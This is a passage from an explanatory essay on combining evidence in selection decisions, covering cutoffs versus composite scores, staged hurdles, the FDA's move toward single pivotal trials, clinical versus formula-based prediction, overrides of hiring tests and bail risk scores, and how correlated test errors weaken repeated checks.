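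The best rule accepts anyone whose chance of being fit is high enough for the cost ratio. If the decider requires a chance of at least 40%, which corresponds to a cost ratio of two-thirds, a candidate who scores 1 on one test needs 0.1 on the other, one who scores 0 needs 1.2, and one who scores −0.3 needs 2.5. Below −0.36, no score on the other test is enough, because even certainty about the other quality would leave the chance under 40%. A high score on one test can therefore make up for a low score on the other when the low score may be noise, but not when the quality it measures is almost certainly missing. As the tests become more accurate, the curved boundary between accepted and rejected candidates approaches a right angle, and separate cutoffs come closer to the best rule. Lord's *Cutting Scores and Errors of Measurement—a Second Case* (1962) reached the same conclusions with a different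 mathematical model.

The average loss from using the wrong rule is smaller than the three candidates suggest. In this example, 250 of 1,000 candidates are fit. Cutoffs at 0 accept about 250 people, including 141 who are fit. With the same number accepted, the best rule would include 143 fit people, the plain sum 138, and random selection about 63. These figures would change with a different amount of noise or with correlated qualities. In this example, though, a decider who prefers separate cutoffs for their simplicity loses very little overall, and most of that loss falls on candidates like Ben.

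The position of the cutoffs matters more. If the pass mark on each test is the level that the job requires, here 0, a candidate who exceeds that level by half a standard deviation on both qualities passes each test only 69% of the time, and both only 48% of the time. For the same reason, an AI model whose dangerous abilities are exactly at a developer's capability threshold (the level at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards) would score below it on half of such noisy tests.

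### Between a sum and a set of cutoffs

One compromise is to set a low floor on every indicator and use the sum to choose among the candidates who clear it. In the example, a floor of −0.36 on each score and a minimum sum of 1 admit Ada and Ben but not Cal, as the 40% rule does. The floor excludes candidates only for scores so low that noise is unlikely to explain them. Candidates can make up for a poor score above the floor with better scores on other indicators.

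Another compromise is the geometric mean, which multiplies n indicators together and takes the nth root. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which rates countries on health, education and income, has combined its three components this way since 2010, when it stopped using the ordinary average. A country with components of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has the same ordinary average as a country with 0.7 on all three, but its geometric mean is only 0.62. A 0 on any component acts as a veto because it makes the whole index 0, but when the components are close together, the index is close to their ordinary average.

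The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the components' logarithms, so the rule is still compensatory, but equal percentage changes count equally. Raising the 0.3 by 0.03 increases the index as much as raising one of the 0.9s by 0.09. Unlike with a sum, changing an indicator's units does not affect the ranking. Moving its zero point still does, so whoever defines zero decides what counts as complete failure.

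The best rule for Ada, Ben and Cal is also of this type, since ranking people by the product of two probabilities gives the same order as ranking them by the geometric mean. But it multiplies the chances that each quality is adequate rather than the raw scores. A decider who can estimate those chances does not need to invent a penalty for uneven results.

### Cheap tests first

Hurdles can save money because testing can stop at a candidate's first failure without changing any decision. In the three-test example, this takes 2,446 tests instead of 3,000. Testing can also stop early under the two-of-three rule, because candidates need the third test only if they passed one of the first two and failed the other. That rule takes 2,228 tests.

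The saving is harder to get when scores are graded, because nobody can calculate a full composite until every result is in. In *The Utility of Personnel Selection Decisions*, Ock and Oswald (2018) studied this trade-off by Monte Carlo simulation, selecting among randomly generated applicants under each rule. They compared the expected job performance of the people selected and the overall utility, which weighs the value of better performance against the cost of testing. The compensatory rule selected better performers. It also had the higher utility in most of the conditions they examined, even though hurdles cost less to run.

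An example in personnelSelectionUtility, modelled on their design, shows when the result is reversed. An employer has 500 applicants for 100 jobs. Giving everyone all four assessments costs $1,000 per applicant, or $500,000 in total. Under the staged alternative, everyone takes the ability, conscientiousness and biodata tests, which cost $100 per applicant, and only the best 125 have the interview, which costs $900 per applicant. The employer then hires the 100 with the highest interview scores. The total is $50,000 + $112,500 = $162,500, which saves $337,500.

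People hired on the full composite perform on average 0.586 standard deviations above the pool, compared with 0.570 for those hired through the hurdles. The guide values one standard deviation of performance at $60,000 per person, which makes the composite's advantage worth about $100,000 and leaves the hurdles $237,000 ahead. But the 0.570 comes from a single simulation with only 1,000 selected applicants, and chance can easily move such an average by 0.03. A direct calculation from the same correlations gives about 0.54. With that figure, the hurdles are only about $60,000 ahead, and the full composite becomes the better choice once a standard deviation of performance is worth a little over $70,000.

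Cheap early stages are therefore worthwhile when the later test is expensive, the early ones are informative enough to remove mostly weak candidates, and a slightly worse hire does little harm. In the example, the employer saves $900 for each applicant it doesn't interview. If the interview cost $200, the employer would save much less than it does now by not interviewing everyone, and it would still lose the good applicants who do badly on the early tests.

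### Hierarchies and polyarchies

*The Architecture of Economic Systems*, a 1986 paper by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, applied the same arithmetic to organisations. It compared two ways of arranging reviewers who sometimes misjudge projects. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if a junior reviewer and then a senior one approve it. In a *polyarchy*, either reviewer can approve a project alone, and a project that one turns down can go to the other. A large company with a chain of approvals resembles a hierarchy, and a market with several independent investors resembles a polyarchy.

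If each reviewer approves a project with probability p, independently of the other, a hierarchy approves it with probability p² and a polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p². The polyarchy accepts more good projects and also more bad ones. With reviewers as accurate as the tests above, the results for 1,000 projects, 800 of them good, are:

| Arrangement | Good projects rejected | Bad projects accepted |
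|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | 152 | 18 |
| One reviewer | 80 | 60 |
| Polyarchy | 8 | 102 |

Moving from a polyarchy to a hierarchy blocks 84 more bad projects and loses 144 more good ones. The move is worthwhile if accepting a bad project does more than about 1.7 times (144/84) as much harm as rejecting a good one. If only half of the projects were good, the hierarchy would block 210 more bad projects and lose 90 more good ones, and the break-even ratio would fall to 0.43. The choice between giving several people a veto and letting any one of them approve a project therefore depends on the quality of the projects submitted as well as on the harm a bad project does.

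Reviewers can partly correct for the arrangement they work in by adjusting their standards. Someone who sees only projects that a colleague has already approved has reason to be more lenient than someone whose approval alone is enough. If each reviewer in a hierarchy demands as much evidence as they would need to approve a project alone, the organisation ends up stricter than any of them intended.

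### Two trials for a new drug

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally expected a new medicine to succeed in two well-controlled trials. By convention, a trial is positive if a useless drug would produce a result that good no more than 2.5% of the time. A useless drug therefore passes two independent trials 0.025² = 0.06% of the time, so the second trial cuts false positives from 250 to 6 per 10,000 useless drugs (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). If each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a real benefit (its *power*), a good drug passes both 81% of the time, so the second trial nearly doubles the share of good drugs that fail, from 10% to 19%.

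What the second trial is worth depends on how many drugs work. Of 1,000 drugs that enter trials:

| Share that work | Good drugs approved, one trial | Good drugs approved, two trials | Useless drugs approved, one trial | Useless drugs approved, two trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 405 | 12.5 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 90 | 81 | 22.5 | 0.6 |

When half of the drugs work, the second trial rejects 12 useless drugs and 45 good ones. When one in ten works, it rejects 22 useless drugs and 9 good ones.

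Applying a separate cutoff to each trial also uses patients inefficiently. A single trial with as many patients as the two combined, held to the same 0.06% false positive rate, would pass 91% of good drugs instead of 81%, because its cutoff applies to all the evidence together. Suppose that one drug's results in its two trials are 1.8 and 3.5 standard errors above no effect, and another's are 2.0 and 2.0. The two-trial rule rejects the first drug, even though its combined evidence is stronger, because 1.8 is below the usual cutoff of 1.96. Separate trials do protect against a flaw in one trial that the other doesn't share, which a single large trial can't do.

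Prasad, then a senior FDA official, and Makary, then the agency's commissioner, announced in February 2026 that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the new default. They argued that even several trials mislead if the comparison treatment is outdated or the outcomes are poorly chosen, and that reviewers could examine one trial more closely. They cite estimates that a pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million. The FDA could still demand a second trial, for example when a drug's mechanism is unclear or the first trial measured only a short-term or surrogate outcome (a stand-in such as a blood count).

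Prasad and Makary's main argument is that laboratory science now gives good reason to expect a drug to work before the trial begins. This is a claim about both the base rate and the strength of the other evidence. A positive trial multiplies the odds that a drug works by 0.9/0.025 = 36. To fully replace a second trial, confirmatory evidence must also be about 36 times as likely to appear for a drug that works as for one that doesn't. Prasad and Makary cite imatinib, a cancer drug that the FDA approved in 2001 on the basis of patients' blood counts and that later greatly reduced deaths. This success shows that biological evidence can be that strong, but it doesn't show how often equally convincing biology has accompanied drugs that failed.

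The FDA was already approving many drugs on the basis of one trial before the announcement. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* (2026) explains that Congress has allowed approval on one trial with confirmatory evidence since 1997, so requiring two was an agency norm, not a legal requirement. According to AgencyIQ figures in BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, 66% of the new molecular entities that the FDA's drug centre approved in 2024 relied on one trial. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017 the most common number of studies behind an approval was one. The announcement mattered mainly because the FDA would now have to explain why one trial wasn't enough, instead of companies having to explain why it was.

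In June the FDA issued a revised draft of its guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). Lawyers disagree about what it establishes. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, treats one trial with confirmatory evidence as the new default. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026) finds no explicit default and says the agency's review divisions will probably keep much of their discretion. The draft offers two routes to approval on one trial. A company can combine an ordinary positive trial with strong outside evidence, or a "highly persuasive" trial with evidence from early-phase studies. As in a composite score, strength in one part makes up for weakness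 in another, so a stronger trial needs less other evidence.

Arnold & Porter also note that the FDA may accept results short of the 2.5% standard in some circumstances, and may find that standard too weak when a drug was unlikely to work before it was tested. In the table above, for example, a fifth of the drugs approved from the 10% pool after one trial are useless. Effectiveness remains a hurdle, but under the draft a drug that clears it must also have benefits that outweigh its risks, and a riskier drug may need a larger and more certain benefit.

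The draft is not binding, and its status is less settled than the February article implied. Prasad left the FDA at the end of April and Makary in May, according to BioSpace's *FDA disavows Makary, Prasad’s papers as lawmaker blasts ‘shoot-from-the-hip’ policymaking*. Kyle Diamantas, who became acting head, then told Congress that two of their other journal articles did not represent agency policy. By 1 December the leadership had changed again, and Sara Brenner was back as acting commissioner (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). The 1997 law makes approval possible for a company that plans only one trial, but the FDA may still ask for a second.

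## Holistic judgement and how well it predicts

FDA reviewers have no formula for weighting the evidence when they decide whether one trial and some laboratory evidence together make a strong enough case. They read the file and form a view, as hiring managers and admissions committees do. In most studies that compare such judgements with a formula, the formula predicts at least as well from the same information, and often better. People weigh evidence differently from one file to the next, and noticing things the formula leaves out rarely makes up for that inconsistency.

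### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed in the 1950s that a judge sees the world only through a set of cues, as if through a lens. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, apply his *lens model* to employers and universities. A researcher runs two regressions on the same cues. One finds the weighted sum that best predicts the outcome, and the other finds the weighted sum that best reproduces the judge's ratings. Four correlations then describe how the judge works:

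- *Predictability* (R) is the correlation between the outcome and the sum that best predicts it. It depends on the cues and not on the judge.
- *Matching* (G) is the correlation between the two sums. It is 1 if the judge gives the cues the right relative weights.
- *Consistency* (S) is the correlation between the judge's actual ratings and the sum that best reproduces them. It is 1 if the judge applies the same weights to every file.
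- *Insight* (C) is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the candidates whom the judge rates higher than their cues suggest also turn out better than their cues suggest.

Together they give the judge's validity:

validity = G × R × S + C × √(1 − R²) × √(1 − S²).

The equation has only two terms because the unexplained parts do not correlate with any weighted sum of the cues. Ratings can therefore correlate with outcomes only through the cues or through insight.

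The section on composite scores used four hiring indicators, for which regression weights gave a validity of .46. Suppose a manager gives the interview three times the weight of each of the others. A sum with those weights has a validity of .43, so G is .43/.46, or .94. If the manager's consistency is .7 and insight is zero, the manager's validity is .94 × .46 × .7 = .30. The poor weights lower validity by .03, and the inconsistency lowers it by another .13. Even with all four indicators, the manager predicts worse than the ability test does alone (.37).

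A manager might rightly depart from fixed weights and give biodata more weight for one applicant because of something that came up in the interview. This would lower consistency but raise insight. To match the regression formula, the manager in the example would need an insight of about .25. Kuncel and colleagues, citing an earlier review of lens-model studies, report that insight is typically zero or very small.

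### Why a model of the judge beats the judge

The weighted sum that best reproduces a judge's ratings can also replace the judge in rating new candidates. Its validity is G × R, which is .43 in the example, compared with .30 for the manager. Like the manager, the model gives interviews too much weight, but it uses the same weights for every candidate.

Dawes's 1979 comparison of weighting methods also covered human judges and models of them, shown here beside the random weights:

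| What they predicted | Judges (average) | Models of the judges (average) | Random weights (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 |
| First-year grades in Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 |
| Faculty ratings in Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 |
| Values of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 |

The models did better than the judges on all four tasks. Random weights with the correct signs did about as well as the models on two tasks and much better on the Oregon ratings. Most of the improvement must therefore come from consistency rather than from distilling the judges' expertise. The judges knew which cues counted for or against a candidate, but their sense of how much each cue mattered added little.

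### Twenty-five comparisons

In a 2013 meta-analysis, Kuncel and colleagues compared how well formulas and expert judgement predict work and academic outcomes. They searched the literature up to 2008 for studies that used both methods to predict the same outcome, and found 17 studies with 25 samples. The experts knew the jobs and organisations in question, and they had all the information the formula used and sometimes more.

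Regression tends to fit chance patterns in a sample, so the table's "formula" column shows a corrected figure, the estimated validity of the best weights in the whole population. The last column shows a stricter correction, an estimate of how well weights from one sample would predict outcomes for the next group of candidates.

| Outcome | Samples | Judgement | Formula | Formula, strictest correction |
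|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | .28 | .44 | .40 |
| Advancement | 5 | .36 | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | .16 | .31 | .31 |
| Grades | 6 | .48 | .58 | .56 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | .46 | .47 | .46 |

The formula predicts job performance much better than holistic judgement does. An employer who takes the top fifth of applicants would hire people whose performance averages 0.62 standard deviations above the pool using the formula (validity .44), and 0.39 above it using holistic judgement (validity .28). For advancement and for academic outcomes other than grades, such as completing a degree, the strictest correction removes the formula's lead.

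Some of the evidence also comes from small samples. The training result is based on 188 people, and judges rated only 161 students for the other academic outcomes. Unpublished studies may be missing. Before any correction, the formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a 1964 study of 38 graduate students, in which faculty ratings had a validity of .74 and the formula .54.

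Some of the formula's largest leads come from small samples with fitted weights. In one sample of 35 people, regression reached .78 and the assessors .35. Five of the nine job-performance samples avoid this problem because their formulas weighted every score equally. In those five, the formula led by .07 to .12, and the averages, weighted by sample size, are about .32 for the formula and .22 for judgement. The absolute lead is smaller than in the full set, but the formula's average is still nearly 50% higher.

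A 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, covered a wider field, with 136 studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than judgement on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and judgement did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In many studies, the two were about equally accurate. Switching from judgement to a formula may therefore improve accuracy only a little, but it seldom makes predictions much worse.

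Human judgement still has predictive value. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between individual assessments and job performance* (2014) pooled 39 studies in which an assessor combined several kinds of evidence into an overall view of a candidate, and found that the assessors' recommendations were useful predictors. This is compatible with Kuncel and colleagues' finding that a formula would usually predict better from the same evidence, since the validity of .28 they reported for holistic judgement is well above zero.

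### Managers who overrule a hiring test

In practice, a formula often produces a recommendation that someone can overrule. To be useful, that person's judgement then needs to improve on the formula only in the cases where they disagree with it. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for a low-skilled service job similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated 48% of applicants green (high potential), 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred.

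Staff turnover was the firms' main problem. The median worker stayed only 99 days and spent the first weeks in paid training. Hoffman and colleagues therefore used length of stay as their main measure of a good hire. The firms introduced the test at different places and times, so the researchers could compare people hired with and without it. Those hired with the test stayed about 25% longer.

The researchers then counted exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired. They divided the count by the largest number of exceptions possible, given who had applied and how many people the manager needed. Across 445 managers, the average rate was about 22%. When a manager's rate was one standard deviation higher, the people hired stayed for 6% to 7% less time. The test lengthened stays by about a quarter at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about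 9% at locations where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

Managers who made many exceptions might simply have had weak green applicants. The data also leave out job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been yellow applicants hired after every green one had declined. To check, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. The exceptions were mistakes on average, because these applicants stayed longer than the lower-rated ones hired first. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4% longer, though that estimate is imprecise. Among applicants passed over for a red one, greens stayed roughly 14% longer and yellows 12% longer.

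The study did not randomly assign managers to high or low rates of exceptions, and the job was simple, individual work. The human resources managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their errors. Hoffman and colleagues mention research in which judgement did add information, including reviewers' assessments of scientific proposals and performance management in a skilled service profession.

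### Judges who overrule a risk score

American bail judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. In many places, the law requires them to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. Comparing their decisions with a formula's is difficult because nobody observes what a detained defendant would have done if released.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues dealt with this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail in New York City. They started with defendants released by lenient judges, because their outcomes were on record. Their algorithm then picked more of these defendants to detain, riskiest first, until its release rate matched that of stricter judges. Because lenient and strict judges saw similar cases, the researchers could compare misconduct at the same release rate. They estimated that the algorithm could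 cut misconduct by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more misconduct. A model of the judges' own decisions also did better than the judges, as one would expect from the lens model.

Those simulations compared an algorithm with judges working alone. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who could see a risk score and a recommendation and often overruled them. For each judge, they compared the observed misconduct rate with the rate the algorithm alone would have produced if it had released the same share of defendants. They estimated the missing outcomes for detained defendants by extending the trend in misconduct from strict to lenient judges to a judge who released everyone below a given score. This method works only because the court assigned cases to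 judges more or less at random.

Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The skilled and unskilled judges overruled the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. Angelova and colleagues built a model of each group's decisions from the recorded facts. The skilled judges did better than their model, so they had insight in the lens model's sense, while the unskilled judges did worse than theirs. In a survey, the skilled judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, and the unskilled judges put more on demographic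 factors such as race. The unskilled judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence.

A court could not have picked out the skilled judges by seniority, since they and the other judges had similar years of experience. The one notable difference in background was that fewer of the skilled judges had worked in law enforcement. An organisation that wants to let only its best reviewers overrule a formula therefore needs a record of how each reviewer's past overrides turned out.

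### The broken leg

The best-known argument for overruling a formula comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* opened this field of research. A formula may correctly predict from a man's habits that he will probably go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore that prediction. The broken leg is decisive and easy to verify, but such events are too rare in past data for the formula to include a weight for them.

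The rule that compares odds with the cost ratio shows how strong such a fact has to be. In the example of 1,000 candidates and three tests, accepting anyone with at least two passes has the lowest total cost when the cost ratio is 4. This lets in 778 fit and 43 unfit candidates, so the odds that an accepted candidate is fit average 18 to 1. A new fact justifies turning one away only if it brings those odds below 4 to 1, so it must be at least 4.5 times as likely to turn up for an unfit candidate as for a fit one. The rejected group contains 22 fit and 157 unfit candidates, so their average odds of being fit are 0.14 to 1. To justify letting one of them in, a fact must be about 28 times as likely to turn up for a fit candidate as for an unfit one.

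A broken leg is strong enough evidence to justify an override in either direction. A good interview impression is unlikely to be enough to rescue a rejected candidate, since even a pass on a fourth test as accurate as the other three would be only 3 times as likely for a fit candidate as for an unfit one. A fail on that test would be 7 times as likely for an unfit one, which is enough to reject an average accepted candidate. When false acceptances are the worse error, overriding an acceptance takes much less evidence than overriding a rejection, so an organisation could reasonably allow only overrides that reject candidates.

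Meehl's argument for overriding a formula in "broken leg" cases is sound, but people see such cases where there are none. Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues (2021) conclude from earlier experiments, in *Education Increases Decision-Rule Use*, that valid exceptions to a formula exist but that people predicting human performance cannot tell which exceptions are valid. The results for managers and bail judges mostly agree with this. Requiring every override to cite a specific fact that someone else can check would exclude mere impressions while still allowing for the broken leg.

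### Other goals and missing data

A decision-maker who seems to predict badly may be pursuing a goal that the formula leaves out. For example, managers might accept hires who leave sooner if they work faster. Hoffman and colleagues tested this with output per hour, which they had for about a quarter of hires. Managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people, and the estimates rule out all but a very small gain. Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for missed court dates, new crimes and violent crimes, and found similar results.

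The objection has more force in university admissions, which have no single legal goal as a bail hearing does. But a university can score each of its goals and include them in the composite, and a committee may not pursue those goals consistently when each member weighs them privately.

Kuncel and colleagues say that decision-makers with no past outcomes from which to estimate weights can take them from published research or ask several experts to set them, then apply the same weights to everyone. They also doubt that judgement has an advantage when circumstances change, because a weighted sum keeps most of its validity unless an indicator starts to count in the opposite direction. They say nobody has observed such a reversal in personnel selection. Their argument assumes that someone already knows which indicators matter. With a new kind of AI model, reviewers may first have to find out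 what could go wrong, and no set of weights can do that. For rare and complex jobs, Kuncel and colleagues suggest that experts make specific predictions that others can later check, so that a record builds up even from a few cases.

### Structured judgement

If people are good at gathering evidence and poor at combining it, an organisation can keep their ratings and restrict how they combine them. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony proposed a method for this in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). Decision-makers first list the few dimensions that matter. They then rate each dimension on the evidence relevant to it, without regard to the other ratings. They discuss the case as a whole and form an overall view only after all the ratings are complete.

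The delay is meant to prevent a halo effect, in which a strong early impression influences later judgements. If an interviewer marks up all four dimensions because they like the applicant, the four ratings are largely one rating repeated, and adding them gains little.

Kahneman had tried the idea in the Israeli army in the 1950s. He had interviewers score recruits on six traits, one at a time, then close their eyes and give an overall rating. He recalled in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that the sum of the six scores predicted soldiers' performance much better than the army's earlier interviews had, and that the closed-eyes rating did as well as the sum. Intuition was useful there, but only after the separate scoring. The case for the 2019 method rests largely on interviews of this kind, and it is less certain that the method works as well for one-off strategic decisions.

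Averaging several judges' ratings also helps, because their inconsistencies partly cancel out. If three managers like the one in the lens-model example rate every applicant independently, and their inconsistency is pure noise, their average rating has a validity of .37 instead of .30. With ten such managers, the validity reaches .41. Adding more managers can't raise it above .43, the validity of the weights they share. The calculation assumes that the managers rate applicants before discussing them, because a discussion can spread one person's error to the whole group.

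Interviews have plenty of room for this kind of improvement. *A meta-analytic perspective on the valid use of subjective human judgement* (2018), a review of medical school admissions, put the average reliability of traditional interviews at .42. This is roughly the correlation to expect between two full interviews of the same applicants with different interviewers and questions. The interviews' validity was about .29 after correcting for measurement error in the outcomes and for the narrow range of people selected. Averaging two separate interviews would raise the reliability to .59 and the validity to about .34, according to the standard formula for repeated measurements.

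Kuncel and colleagues suggest further compromises for organisations that won't give up judgement. A formula can reduce a large pool to a shortlist. Experts can start from the formula's score and make only limited adjustments, or the decision-maker can see the formula's score and the experts' view side by side, with an explanation of any difference. If experts also write down why they departed from the score, the organisation can later check whether they were right. Kuncel and colleagues proposed these as ideas for research and did not test them.

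### Why practitioners resist formulas

Despite this evidence, few practitioners have adopted formulas. In a 1987 survey that Kuncel and colleagues cite, only 2% of people who carried out individual assessments used purely mechanical methods, and nearly half combined statistics with judgement.

Neumann and colleagues list several reasons why professionals prefer judgement to formulas. Judgement gives them more autonomy and status, and they have more confidence in it. Many also believe that they learn from their mistakes and can tell when a formula is wrong, though outcomes in this field are too noisy for either belief to hold. According to the 2018 admissions review, medical schools also keep holistic review because of tradition and physicians' attachment to clinical intuition, and to pursue diversity without legally prohibited quotas.

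Some of this resistance comes from not knowing why decision rules predict better. Neumann and colleagues asked 171 people, most of them students, to predict real people's performance with a decision rule available. Participants who first watched a short video explaining why such rules predict better followed the rule more closely and made more accurate predictions that day, but the gain in accuracy had disappeared a month later. Earlier experiments had found that paying people for accuracy made them abandon the rule, but in this study payment slightly increased their use of it.

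*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. This preference weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. Experienced forecasters relied on the advice less than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy. The people whom organisations trust to overrule a formula may therefore be the most likely to overrule it too often.

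### Deciding with AI advice

Advice can change a decision without improving the prediction behind it. The economist Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation in only some cases. In marginal cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. This fits the explanation that the recommendation protected judges from blame if a released defendant reoffended. A release committee that can point to a favourable score may feel similarly protected, so its agreement with the score is weak evidence that the score is right.

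Better advice can also make people less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI recommendations of differing quality. Recruiters with the weaker AI, mainly the experienced ones, learned to work with it and improved. Those with the better AI put in less effort and judged applications less accurately. An organisation that keeps a person in charge as a safeguard should therefore check how often that person catches errors, for example by planting known bad recommendations among the real ones.

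It is clearer that AI can help collect the evidence. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment in which about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs were interviewed by either a human or an AI, while human recruiters made every hiring decision. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers and 17% more applicants staying in the job for at least 30 days. The experiment covered entry-level work and did not test how well an AI model would make the hiring decisions.

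A language model that reads a whole file and gives a verdict is in some respects a holistic judge. Nobody has set how much each piece of evidence counts, and the model may count details that nobody meant to include. Researchers can study it with the lens model as they would a person, by collecting its ratings of many past files and comparing them with what happened to the candidates. A model can give the same answer every time a prompt is repeated and still weigh the same evidence differently in a differently worded file, so repeating the prompt is not a sufficient test of consistency. Averaging ten runs of one model reduces the random variation between runs but leaves the model's systematic errors, whereas ten people who read the file separately are less likely to make the same mistake.

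## Tests that fail together, repeated attempts and picking the best of many

Separate tests can share errors, as repeated runs of one AI model do. Requiring a candidate to pass all of them then gives much less protection than the same number of independent tests would. Evaluators also overrate candidates when they count only the best of several attempts, or when they accept the highest score in a large field without adjusting for luck.

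### One hidden cause

Suppose the same 1,000 candidates, 800 of them fit, take the same three tests, each of which passes 90% of the fit and 30% of the unfit. This time, a fifth of the unfit have a defect that none of the tests can detect, so they pass all three. For example, the defect might appear only in long tasks, while all three tests use short ones. The other unfit candidates pass each test 12.5% of the time, independently. Each test still passes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 30% of the unfit, so someone who checked the tests one at a time would see no difference.

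An unfit candidate now passes all three tests with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ = 0.202, compared with 0.027 when the tests err independently. Requiring three passes still rejects 27.1% of fit candidates, because the tests still err independently on them.

| Tests passed | Fit | Unfit, independent errors | Unfit, common cause | Odds of being fit, independent errors | Odds of being fit, common cause |
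|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 583 | 5 | 40 | 108 to 1 | 14.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 194 | 38 | 7 | 5.1 to 1 | 29.6 to 1 |
| 1 | 22 | 88 | 46 | 0.24 to 1 | 0.47 to 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 69 | 107 | 0.01 to 1 | 0.01 to 1 |

The harm from the common cause depends on the rule, and it is greatest for the deciders who most want to avoid false acceptances. A decider with a cost ratio of 4, who requires two passes out of three, is barely affected, admitting 47 unfit candidates instead of 43. A decider with a cost ratio of 20 requires all three passes and expects a loss of about 325 units from errors. The actual loss is 1,023 units, more than the 800 from rejecting everyone.

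Adding a fourth test with the same blind spot slightly lowers the odds that a candidate who passes every test is fit, to 13 to 1. If the fourth test instead passes 30% of all unfit candidates, including those with the hidden defect, the odds rise to 43 to 1. Even a much weaker test, which passes 90% of the fit and 60% of the unfit, raises them to 22 to 1 if it does not share the other tests' blind spot.

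### When a perfect record is weaker evidence

In the common-cause example, a candidate with two passes and a fail is more likely to be fit than one with three passes. The fail rules out the hidden defect, because candidates with that defect never fail. Unfit candidates without the defect rarely pass twice. Nearly all the unfit candidates with three passes have the hidden defect.

A longer perfect record can be less convincing than a shorter one. The odds of being fit are 12 to 1 after one pass and 15 to 1 after two, but they fall to 7 to 1 after ten passes and 2.4 to 1 after twenty. Fit candidates occasionally fail by bad luck, so few of them pass twenty tests in a row, while every candidate with the hidden defect does.

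Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, worked through the same effect in police line-ups. Based on earlier experiments, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also supposed that 1% of line-ups are so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt peaks at 94% with three unanimous witnesses and falls to 52% with thirteen. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a court that unanimously found a defendant guilty of a capital crime had to acquit.

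The effect depends on candidates with the hidden defect passing more reliably than fit candidates. Suppose instead that they pass each test 90% of the time, just as fit candidates do, and that other unfit candidates pass 15% of the time. Three passes give odds of 20 to 1, and two passes and a fail give 10 to 1, so the perfect record is again the stronger evidence. Gunn and colleagues also point out that if a faulty procedure still distinguishes the two groups slightly, enough results will eventually restore certainty.

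Deciders seldom know which of these cases they are in. A decider with a cost ratio of 20 who applied the first case literally would accept candidates with one fail and reject those with none. Anyone could exploit that rule by failing a test on purpose. A more sensible response to an unusually clean record is to check the tests, preferably with a different kind of test.

### The effective number of tests

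A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much correlation reduces the value of extra tests. Suppose that n tests have errors with the same variance v, and that the errors of any two tests correlate at r. The average of the n results then has an error variance of

v × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

The average of m independent tests has an error variance of v / m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of tests:

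m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten tests whose errors have a correlation of r = .5 are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × .5) = 1.8 independent tests. A hundred are worth 1.98, and the limit is 1/r, or 2, however many tests are added. With a correlation of .1, ten tests are worth 5.3 independent ones.

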